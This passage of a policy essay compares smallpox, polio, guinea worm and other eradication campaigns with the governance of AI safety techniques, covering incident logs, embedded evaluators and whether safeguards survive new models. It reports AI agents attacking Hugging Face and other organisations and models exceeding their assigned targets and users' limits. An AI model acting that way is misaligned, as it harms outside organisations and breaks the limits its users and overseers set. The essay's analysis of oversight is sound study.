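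AI failures are arguably easier to trace than infections. A developer can record every command an agent runs and every message it sends. METR could count the messages exchanged during the Hugging Face attack, whereas smallpox investigators had to ask patients to recall whom they had met weeks earlier. Many Indian health workers failed to find the source of an outbreak and wrote "sporadic" on the form.

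Logs help only if somebody reads them, and AI agents produce far more than people can read. Another AI system can search them, but it may miss a kind of failure that nobody told it to look for. The developer decides what to record and how long to keep it, and a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may keep no logs at all. Some failures, such as a subtle flaw in a long computer program, also look like ordinary work and have no visible sign comparable to the smallpox rash.

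Logs therefore make a suspected AI problem easier to investigate than a suspected smallpox case was, but smallpox was much easier to notice. Logs help most with closed models whose developers keep full records and let outsiders examine them, and least with open-weight models running on private computers.

AI companies also have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as India's health officers had. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Such scrutiny is reasonable after a serious failure. But if only the companies that disclose failures are investigated, others have a reason to hide theirs, and the most open developer may look like the most dangerous one, as India did in 1974.

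India's experience suggests that people should be punished more severely for hiding failures than for having them, and that junior staff should be able to report failures without going through their superiors. For AI, a public body could pay rewards for reports of serious incidents and protect the employees who make them. Unlike an Indian villager, an AI researcher may risk a very large salary by reporting, so legal protection would probably matter more than the reward.

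### What evaluators inside companies need to see

In 2026, outside evaluators saw more than test scores. METR studied the reasoning and messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the UK institute tested a model before release with some of its safeguards removed. But each examined only one incident or one model. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to place inside their companies could follow the work continuously and compare a published policy with what the staff do.

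But a promise of access like an employee's doesn't settle what evaluators can see or disclose, since companies keep some information from their own employees and can forbid them to discuss the rest. Without access to the records of internal agents, evaluators could not have discovered the Hugging Face attack themselves. If they had access but needed the company's permission to publish, they might have discovered the attack and been unable to warn anyone.

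Members of the smallpox commissions decided each day which places to visit, and AI evaluators would similarly need to choose which models and logs to examine. WHO included experts from countries that would suffer if a commission's conclusion was wrong. For AI, these might be specialists from other governments, or from competing developers if there were limits on what they could copy. A commission also had to be free to withhold approval until a country did more, and AI evaluators would need the same freedom with developers.

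Evaluators could also copy the check built into the pockmark surveys. With the company's agreement, a separate team could plant known failures in the logs, and perhaps in some of the models, without telling the evaluators where. If the evaluators found nearly all of them, a report of no other serious problems would deserve some confidence. If they missed half, they probably missed many real failures too.

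## Whether success lasts

People could finish eradicating smallpox because the virus had no animal host to return from once it stopped passing from person to person. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* points out that while the virus still circulated anywhere, jet airliners could bring it back within hours to a country that had spent years eliminating it.

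When smallpox disappeared, the vaccine's dangers became a reason to stop using it. Geddes (2024), in *From smallpox to mpox*, reports that between 14 and 52 of every million first-time recipients had a potentially life-threatening reaction. That risk was worth taking only while people could still catch smallpox. Britain and the United States had stopped routinely vaccinating children by the early 1970s. By the end of the decade, routine vaccination had ended almost everywhere except in the American armed forces, and governments could spend the money on other things.

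Some work had to continue after smallpox was eradicated. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, criticise the standard definition of eradication, under which "intervention measures are no longer needed". The virus that causes an eradicated disease may still exist in a freezer. They want the definition to include continuing efforts to stop the disease from returning, which require surveillance and a plan for responding to an outbreak.

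### The Birmingham infection

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England. She worked above a laboratory that kept the virus, but investigators have never agreed on how it reached her. Caplan and Mamo note that she had not been vaccinated recently, because Britain no longer offered routine vaccination. Parker died, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Health workers vaccinated people around the two patients, and the outbreak spread no further.

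In an earlier accident, in 1973, a worker at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox and survived, but two visitors to the hospital that first treated her caught it and died. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011) explains that such accidents led the World Health Assembly to limit the number of laboratories with the virus. In 1976 the Assembly urged laboratories to destroy any stocks they did not need, and the next year it decided that only WHO's collaborating centres should keep the virus.

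The Birmingham outbreak made this more urgent. By late 1978 WHO had identified 76 laboratories with smallpox virus, and 65 of them had destroyed their stocks or sent them to a collaborating centre. By 1983 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Their collections are now at the CDC in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian research centre in Siberia.

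WHO's count depended on governments reporting their stocks and on laboratories knowing what they had. In 2014, six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s turned up in a Maryland laboratory (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). WHO's advisory committee heard later that year that the vials contained viable virus. They had gone unnoticed for more than 30 years after the United States supposedly gathered all its stocks in Atlanta.

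### Whether to destroy the last stocks

According to Science First Hand's *Smallpox under control*, a WHO committee decided in 1986 to preserve the virus's genetic information in a harmless form and destroy the remaining virus later. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date of June 1999 for destroying it. The assembly then allowed the two laboratories holding the virus to keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 extended this "temporary" permission again.

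People who want to keep the virus argue that researchers need it to develop drugs and tests, and that unknown stocks may exist elsewhere. When the assembly debated the question in 2011, the United States and Russia feared that other countries had secretly kept the virus, according to the newspaper Dawn.

Those who want to destroy the remaining virus stocks reply that manufacturers can make vaccine without them and scientists already have the virus's genetic sequence. Asher notes that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that approved research with live virus was growing when it should have been ending.

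The possible existence of secret smallpox stocks is a reason to keep the known ones only if research on them could lead to better drugs or tests, because a country could vaccinate its people after an attack without having any of the virus itself. The People's Health Movement records that in 2019 WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine research beyond the studies it had already approved. The committee was divided on whether work on tests required live virus, but thought that drug development still did.

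Regulators approved one smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in the United States in 2018 and another in Russia in 2022. WHO reports rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat among mpox patients who needed long treatment. The committee therefore wants more drugs, and that need is now probably the best argument for keeping the virus. But each further year of storage brings some risk of an accident or theft.

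The assembly last considered whether to keep the virus in 2024. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the assembly "endorsed" continued retention, with another review due in 2029 or sooner. WHO's report to the 2025 assembly is milder, saying that members noted the benefits of the research and that it should continue. WHO inspects both laboratories every two years. Its inspectors visited Atlanta in spring 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

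Hammond, who wrote for a group that campaigns to destroy the stocks, argues that they belong to the international community and that the assembly can withdraw its permission at any time. But WHO cannot force either government to hand over the virus. Destroying it would also be less final now than in 1986. Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology* warns that advances in biology mean smallpox might return from somewhere other than a known laboratory.

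### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union also kept smallpox for use as a weapon, although it had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It had at first opposed the British proposal for such a treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the United States had announced the end of its own offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

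Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation that ran part of it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected to the United States, writes in *Biohazard* that the programme grew for about twenty years after the treaty and stockpiled "dozens of tons of plague and smallpox" near Moscow and other cities. For the first several of those years, the Soviet Union was also giving vaccine to the eradication campaign.

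The evidence that the programme existed is strong, because several former insiders have described it, including some who stayed in Russia. The size of the smallpox stockpile is much less certain. Alibek's figure combines two diseases, and Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most important decisions. Zilinskas adds that the Ministry of Defence ran the larger part of the programme, which remains unknown in the open literature.

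Even Zhdanov, who proposed the eradication campaign in 1958, may have been involved in the weapons programme. *Deception & Misdirection*, published by the Capital Research Center, a conservative American group, reports that by 1973 he chaired a scientific council on molecular biology. Igor Domaradskij, his deputy on the council, later called it the "brains" of the weapons programme. If Domaradskij's memoir is right, Zhdanov probably knew about the weapons work, but that doesn't show he had weapons in mind in 1958.

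The Soviet Union's support for eradication was still real. Its vaccine saved lives, and the end of smallpox made its borders safer. But a state can fully support a shared goal while secretly keeping the means to undo it. Eradication made the Soviet smallpox weapon more dangerous, because fewer people were immune after vaccination stopped. WHO's commissions were looking for infected people and could not have found virus in a military freezer.

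An AI developer could similarly use a safety technique in every model it sells and keep a version without it. The developer might have a good reason, as when the UK government's institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. But someone could steal the unprotected version, or the developer could use it for work that its public models would refuse. An inspector who checked only the public models would wrongly conclude that adoption was complete.

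### Mpox and lost immunity

Ending smallpox vaccination also removed some protection against mpox, a less deadly disease caused by a related virus. Doctors identified the first human case in 1970, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Unlike the smallpox virus, the mpox virus lives in animals, so it could keep infecting people after smallpox was eradicated. Scientists expected outbreaks to grow as immunity declined, but in the 1980s they concluded that mpox was unlikely to persist in humans.

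Geddes describes how the epidemiologist Anne Rimoin and her colleagues looked for mpox in the Congo in the mid-2000s. They found it 20 times as often as researchers had in the same areas in the 1980s. People with an old smallpox vaccination were about one-fifth as likely to catch it as those without one.

That difference suggests that the vaccine still gave considerable protection decades later. Immunity fades in each vaccinated person, but the larger change may be that so many people have been born since vaccination ended. The increase also had other causes. War pushed people deeper into Congo's forests and made them more dependent on wild animals for food, and the virus became more contagious.

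WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths in 145 countries and territories between January 2022 and July 2026. The true numbers are certainly higher, since many patients in poor countries are never tested. Even so, ending routine smallpox vaccination was probably right. About 130 million children are born each year, and at the rates Geddes gives, vaccinating all of them with the old vaccine would cause 1,800 to 6,800 potentially life-threatening reactions a year.

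Rimoin criticizes governments for investing too little in surveillance after they stopped vaccinating against smallpox. Active surveillance for mpox in the Congo ended in 1986, and for years afterwards nobody knew how far the disease had spread. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they dropped an old safeguard because the failure it addressed had become rare. The safeguard might also have been preventing other failures that nobody had thought to measure.

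### Whether safety techniques survive new models

An AI safety technique has to work on each new model a developer trains, and the results can get worse from one model to the next. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within users' limits.

These examples are good evidence against assuming that a new model will be at least as safe as the one before it, even when the same company makes both. They do not prove that any particular technique stopped working, because the institute's tests measured one kind of behaviour and OpenAI may have changed its training in ways outsiders cannot see.

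Precautions against a single flaw can sometimes end. OpenAI's agents found a weakness in Brotli, a compression tool, and once an organisation had installed the corrected version, it no longer needed protection against that weakness. It is much harder to see when precautions against a whole class of dangers could end. For example, precautions against models that could help someone make a pathogen could stop only if nobody could obtain such a model, or if other defences made its help useless.

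Neither seems likely soon, partly because open-weight models can last indefinitely. The smallpox virus died out in the wild when it ran out of people to infect, but a copy of a model on a private computer doesn't need to spread to survive.

Most AI safety techniques are therefore better compared to lasting control of a disease such as seasonal flu than to the eradication of smallpox. The flu virus keeps changing, so manufacturers have to update the vaccine, and health services plan to offer it every year.

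### What lasting control does to the incentive to invest

Suppose a safety technique prevents harm worth B a year, but each year there is a chance d that new models make it useless. If the first year's benefit is certain and r is the discount rate, the technique is worth

B/(r + d)

If the technique never becomes useless, d is zero, and the formula is the same as the one for the value of smallpox eradication. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the technique is then worth about 33 years of benefits. If d is 50 percent, it is worth only 1.9 years, so the most anyone should pay for it falls by about 94 percent.

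It may also be harder to raise money for work that never ends. In 1958 Zhdanov could offer governments the prospect of finishing within about ten years, but nobody can honestly promise AI developers that their safety work will end. A developer may also be tempted to skip safety work on one model, especially if the last few caused no harm.

However, lasting control has an advantage for investors in that its benefits start early and do not depend on everyone finishing, unlike the savings from ending smallpox vaccination. A technique that makes one developer's models safer reduces risk immediately, even if no other developer uses it. Reapplying it may also cost little, because the developer is training a new model anyway.

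If individual techniques are likely to be short-lived, funders should put more of their money into things that can still be useful after a technique fails, such as shared tests, experienced evaluators and methods for finding new techniques. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are an example, since other developers could use the same procedure on later models. The tests would need updating, but that should be easier than starting again.

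### Whether a general solution could last

The opposing view is that AI safety needs constant renewal only because current techniques are narrow. A technique that relied on something all models share could keep working as models became more capable. Developers could build it into their training software, so that leaving it out would take more effort than including it. A safe model could then help train and check its successor.

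Some evidence supports this view. Developers still use forms of the human feedback method from 2017, and the methods that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on larger models. But a method can remain in use without preventing new kinds of failure. In 2026, agents from the companies that trained their models on human feedback still broke into other organisations.

Protection that passes from one model to the next would also have to pass very reliably. If each model had a 95 percent chance of passing it on, and nobody noticed the failures, the protection would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations, or a little over three years if a new model appeared every four months. With a 99 percent chance for each model, this would rise to about 90 percent. Developers could stop the failures from accumulating by testing every model and repairing the faults they found, but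 they would have to keep testing indefinitely.

A general solution could still make lasting control much easier, because researchers would not have to find a new technique for every generation of models. But someone could train a model without it, so governments would have to keep looking for such models. The Soviet programme suggests that they should look even in countries whose leaders sincerely support the solution.

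## Which features mattered, judged by other eradication programmes

The smallpox campaign had many advantages, and its history alone cannot show which of them it needed. Other eradication programmes can help, because some shared several of these advantages and still failed. People have tried to eradicate seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and guinea worm. They have eradicated smallpox and also rinderpest, a disease of cattle, so there are two successes to compare with the rest.

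A feature was not sufficient for success if a programme had it and still failed, and not necessary if a programme succeeded without it. This reasoning is better at ruling out explanations than at proving one, because six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and there are only eight programmes, which also differed in many other respects. Hindsight can also distort the comparison, since a budget tends to look adequate after a success and too small after a failure.

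### Yellow fever and malaria

In 1901 health officers stopped the transmission of yellow fever in Havana by destroying the breeding sites of the mosquitoes that carry the virus from person to person. Miller and colleagues recount that the Rockefeller Foundation set out in 1915 to eradicate the disease worldwide. Transmission seemed to have stopped in the Americas by 1928, but cases then reappeared. By 1932 it was clear that the virus also lived in wild animals, chiefly monkeys, and could return from them to any town that had got rid of it.

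Fred Soper, an American epidemiologist, then tried to eradicate the mosquito from the Americas. In 1961 he reported that he had largely succeeded except in the United States, which gave the programme little support. By the 1980s the mosquito was back in Central and South America. The United States was the richest country in the campaign, so a lack of money or skill cannot explain every failure to take part.

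WHO's malaria campaign began in 1955 and relied mainly on spraying the inside of houses with the insecticide DDT. It cost more than $2 billion, nearly seven times what all countries together spent on the Intensified Programme against smallpox. *Towards the endgame and beyond* attributes the malaria campaign's failure mainly to mosquitoes evolving resistance to the insecticides and malaria parasites evolving resistance to the drugs. The campaign also imposed one rigid plan on very different places, did little research and rarely involved local people. A more flexible campaign might have lasted longer, but it would still have needed new insecticides and drugs.

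Of all the failed programmes, malaria eradication most resembles the problem of AI safeguards that attackers learn to defeat. Insecticide spraying worked well at first, then less well because people had used it so widely. AI developers have an advantage because they can sometimes change a safeguard within days, while a new insecticide takes years to develop.

The failure also hurt other programmes. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, several aid agencies made it their policy not to pay for another eradication effort, and this attitude persisted throughout the smallpox campaign.

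The hookworm and yaws campaigns failed for other reasons. The hookworm campaign, which began in 1907, used drugs that reduced the number of worms in people's bodies but did not cure the infection. Yaws is a disfiguring infection of the skin and bones, and the campaign against it, from 1954 to 1967, had a much better treatment, an injection of long-acting penicillin. But health workers stopped giving it before they had found the remaining cases.

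### Polio

The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, when the disease was endemic in more than 100 countries. Since then cases have fallen by more than 99 percent, and two of the three types of wild poliovirus have disappeared. By 2013 the campaign had cost over $9 billion, about 30 times the cost of smallpox eradication, without adjusting for inflation.

Like smallpox, polio has no animal host, and volunteers can give the cheap vaccine as drops. But only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so most people who spread the virus don't know they have it. If each infection carries that risk independently, a chain of 200 infections has about a 37 percent chance of paralysing nobody, and a chain of 500 has about an 8 percent chance. Health workers therefore cannot contain polio by vaccinating the people around each patient, as they did for smallpox, because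 by the time they find a paralysed child the virus may have infected hundreds of others.

The oral polio vaccine is also hard to use well, because each child needs several doses and the drops work less well where other gut infections are common. The drops contain weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. Where many children are unvaccinated, this virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. In 2016 countries removed the type 2 virus from the routine drops because wild type 2 had been eradicated, but outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 then grew. In 2024 vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more children than wild virus did. Miller and colleagues point out that in 1988 nobody had agreed on a long-term plan for ending polio vaccination.

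Politics has interrupted the campaign too. In 2003 political and religious leaders in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, halted vaccination because they believed the vaccine would sterilise girls. People there had some reason to distrust foreign medicine, because the drug company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on local children during a meningitis epidemic in 1996, and families said they had never properly consented. The boycott lasted about 11 months, until officials found a vaccine supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. By then the virus was spreading from northern Nigeria, and it eventually reached about 20 countries that had been free of polio. Nigeria did eventually stop wild polio transmission, so such a refusal need not be permanent.

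Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The counts below come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) and, for Pakistan in 2026, from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026, incomplete | 42 (to 25 October) | 11 (to 1 December) | At least 53 |

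People disagree about why Afghanistan's polio cases have doubled. In autumn 2024 the Taliban suspended house-to-house vaccination, so parents had to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. In VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), a former UNICEF officer blames the suspension, along with malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026).

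Neither explanation fully fits the timing. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives only six Afghan cases for 2023, so the rise began before the suspension. Cases then fell slightly in 2025, the first full year of the suspension. Pakistan's cases were falling when Afghanistan's doubled, which makes imported virus a weaker explanation. The two causes may also work together, because children in returning families are more likely to miss vaccination when vaccinators do not visit homes.

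Pakistan still sends polio vaccinators from house to house, and they face armed attacks. In the first four days of November 2026, gunmen kidnapped four polio workers and a supervisor and killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a team. Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026) reports that militants spread the same false story about sterilisation that circulated in Kano. The country planned to send more than 400,000 workers to reach 45 million children in December. Smallpox teams ended transmission in Afghanistan in 1972 and in Pakistan in 1974, before the long recent conflicts in both countries.

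Funding has also fallen. The United States, long one of the largest donors, left WHO in January 2026, and other governments cut their aid budgets. In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, said its 2026 budget would be 40 percent smaller. Pledges made that December would close much of the longer-term gap. The cuts cannot easily explain the latest case counts, because Pakistan and Afghanistan both depend on the partnership and their counts moved in opposite directions. The damage may appear later and in other countries, since a country that tests fewer samples may be slow to detect a virus that paralyses few of the people it infects.

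### Guinea worm

Guinea worm has come closest to following smallpox. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, and if the patient cools the sore in water, the worm releases more larvae. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that there were about 3.5 million cases in 1986, when the centre, a charity founded by former US President Jimmy Carter, took over the campaign. There were 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

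The campaign did this without a vaccine or medicine. Volunteers taught their neighbours to filter water through cloth and keep patients away from ponds, and treated the water with a chemical that kills the larvae. People who reported a case often received $100 or more, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*, and in 2025 health workers investigated more than a million rumours. The Carter Center has put $500 million into the work.

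A programme can therefore bring a disease very close to zero without a vaccine. But filtering drinking water protects people from Guinea worm only as long as they keep doing it, and someone who has had the disease can catch it again. In 1995 Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire of nearly six months in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could reach the villages. They could hand out filters but could not make anyone immune, and South Sudan still had two human cases in 2025.

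Dogs are now the larger problem. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, a CDC report, states that transmission in dogs has complicated eradication since 2012. It counts 664 infected animals in 2024, and the Carter Center's provisional figure for 2025 is about 680. Nearly two-thirds were in Cameroon, which had no human cases. A later Carter Center newsletter (2026) reports that floods in 2024 stopped people from tethering their dogs, and that dogs could get at discarded fish waste. Cameroon then increased its efforts, and in the first three months of 2026 it had 52 infections, down from 151 a year earlier.

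WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* says that the target "still feels some distance away". The disease remains endemic in six countries, and war limits access to parts of Mali, Sudan and South Sudan. When the campaign began, the disease seemed to infect only humans, and its organisers discovered late that eradication would also require stopping infection in animals.

### Rinderpest

The second success was against rinderpest, a viral disease related to measles that killed most of the cattle it infected. An epidemic in the 1890s destroyed herds and caused famine across eastern and southern Africa. A joint African campaign in the 1960s and 1970s almost ended it there. Governments then let vaccination and surveillance lapse, and by the early 1980s the disease had spread across much of the continent again.

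In 1994 the Food and Agriculture Organization, a United Nations body, began a global programme to eradicate rinderpest. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international bodies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. The total cost is uncertain because many governments and donors paid for the work over several decades, but a commonly quoted estimate is about $5 billion.

Rinderpest had much in common with smallpox. One dose of vaccine gave lasting immunity, researchers developed a version that did not need refrigeration, and independent laboratories checked its quality. In parts of Sudan and Ethiopia where government vets could not safely work, local herders learned to vaccinate the animals. They had good reason to help, because their cattle were their livelihood.

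Rinderpest also complicates the usual explanation that eradication succeeds when a disease has no wild animal host. It infected buffalo and other wild animals, and a mild form in wildlife became apparent only near the end of the campaign. Eradication still succeeded because the wild herds could not keep the virus going for long once the cattle around them were immune. An eradication programme therefore needs there to be no other host that can sustain the disease alone. The comparison with smallpox is limited because vets can kill sick animals or ban their sale, which nobody can do with human patients.

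### Which features separate success from failure

The table compares the two successes with the four other programmes that have the best records. Several entries are matters of judgement, especially those about money and incentives.

| Programme | No host that can sustain it alone, apart from people or cattle | Visible cases | Lasting and simple intervention | Gains for every participant | Adequate money | Political access |
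|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox: eradicated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Barely | Yes, in the end |
| Rinderpest: eradicated | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in the end | Yes, in the end |
| Guinea worm: unfinished | No; dogs | Yes, after a year | Simple but not lasting | Modest; it rarely kills | Mostly | Not in some war zones |
| Polio: unfinished | Yes | About 1 in 200 | Partly; several doses | Small where cases are few | Yes, until recent cuts | Not in parts of two countries |
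| Malaria: failed | Yes, for the main parasites | Partly | No; resistance | Large | Large but insufficient | Mostly |
| Yellow fever: failed | No; monkeys | Partly | No; mosquitoes return | Uneven | Uncertain | Not fully in the United States |

The two successful programmes, against smallpox and rinderpest, differed most clearly from the others in the intervention they used. In both, one or two visits from a health worker gave a person or an animal years of protection. The other programmes depended on measures that people had to repeat or that stopped working.

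A one-dose vaccine also makes access easier, because a team can use a short truce or a single visit, whereas polio vaccinators have to return to the same hostile district several times a year. Both successful campaigns finished in places with civil wars, so war alone does not prevent eradication, but it does much more harm when the work has to be repeated constantly.

A disease can probably be eradicated only if no host other than humans can sustain it alone. This is clearly not sufficient, because polio has no such host and has survived almost four decades of eradication efforts. Visibility is not sufficient either. Nobody mistakes an emerging guinea worm for another disease, yet the campaign against it has taken 40 years. Still, polio shows that invisible infections make every other part of eradication harder.

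Total spending does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The malaria and polio programmes each cost many times as much as the smallpox programme, partly because they ran longer. A severe shortage of money can still cause a programme to fail, but there is little evidence that adequate funding would have eradicated malaria with the tools of 1955.

The importance of incentives is harder to judge. Every country would gain from the end of malaria, yet the disease persists, so a shared interest is not enough for eradication. But a weak interest may explain why the last stage is slow. Miller and colleagues observe that some countries have given guinea worm low priority because it kills so few people, as Barrett's model would predict for the last countries to finish.

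AI safety techniques are weakest on the feature that best distinguishes successful eradication programmes from failed ones, because developers have to reapply the techniques to each model and attackers adapt to them. Access may be easier than it was for eradication programmes, because there are few frontier developers and evaluators can visit them safely.

### The Montreal Protocol

All these programmes relied mainly on persuasion and help. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also changed what countries gained by staying out. The chemicals, mostly chlorofluorocarbons, were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and a country that kept making them could have taken business from those that stopped.

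To deal with this, the treaty's members agreed not to trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to stop importing certain products that contained them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose markets instead of gaining them. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined, so the first members did not have to act alone.

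Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wanted to join once enough others had. In the earlier example of ten AI developers, competition left the tenth 3 worse off if it adopted a technique that all its rivals used. If the rivals' governments closed their markets to any developer that refused the technique, and the tenth would lose more than 3 by being shut out, it would adopt the technique without being paid.

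Countries also had reasons to join besides the threat of trade restrictions. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries, which also had longer to comply. China joined the next year and India the year after that. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The trade restrictions and the fund applied at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, and the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

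Smallpox eradication needed no such threat, because no country could take business from its neighbours by keeping the disease. For costly AI safeguards, the Montreal Protocol is therefore the closer precedent. Its main weakness as a precedent is that market restrictions work only on developers who want to sell something, so they would do little about a model that anyone can download for free. Scientists can also check compliance with the protocol by sampling the atmosphere, a method that cannot detect unsafe AI models. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in one banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

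### Whether smallpox eradication was lucky

A rival explanation is that smallpox eradication succeeded where other programmes failed partly because it was lucky. Its leaders thought so. Henderson spoke of the narrowest of margins, and he and his colleagues wrote in *Lessons and Benefits* that success was uncertain even in the final months. In several countries, they said, resources were barely sufficient and "fortuitous and unpredictable political developments" decided the outcome. They were well placed to know, but they were also warning against attempts to eradicate other diseases, which gave them a reason to stress how close they had come to failing.

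The campaign also had plenty of bad luck. Health workers stopped transmission in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, but refugees brought the disease back after the war of independence, and it was not eliminated again until 1975. In August 1976 teams contained the last outbreak in Ethiopia, but war and the flight of refugees had already carried smallpox into Somalia. The campaign recovered both times because the vaccine still worked and patients were still easy to recognise. Such features let a programme survive setbacks that might end a programme without them.

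These features do not make success certain. Suppose the campaign passed through five moments at which it could have collapsed, such as the 1966 budget vote, and had an 80 percent chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving all five would have been only 33 percent. A second attempt with the same odds would have raised the chance of at least one success to 55 percent, but donors might not have paid for it, given how they reacted to the failure of malaria eradication.

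The campaign was also lucky in its timing. Smallpox vaccine can cause a severe and sometimes fatal infection in people with weakened immune systems, and HIV spread through much of Africa in the 1980s, shortly after the campaign finished. Mass vaccination would then have been much more dangerous, and health workers often could not have known whom to leave out.
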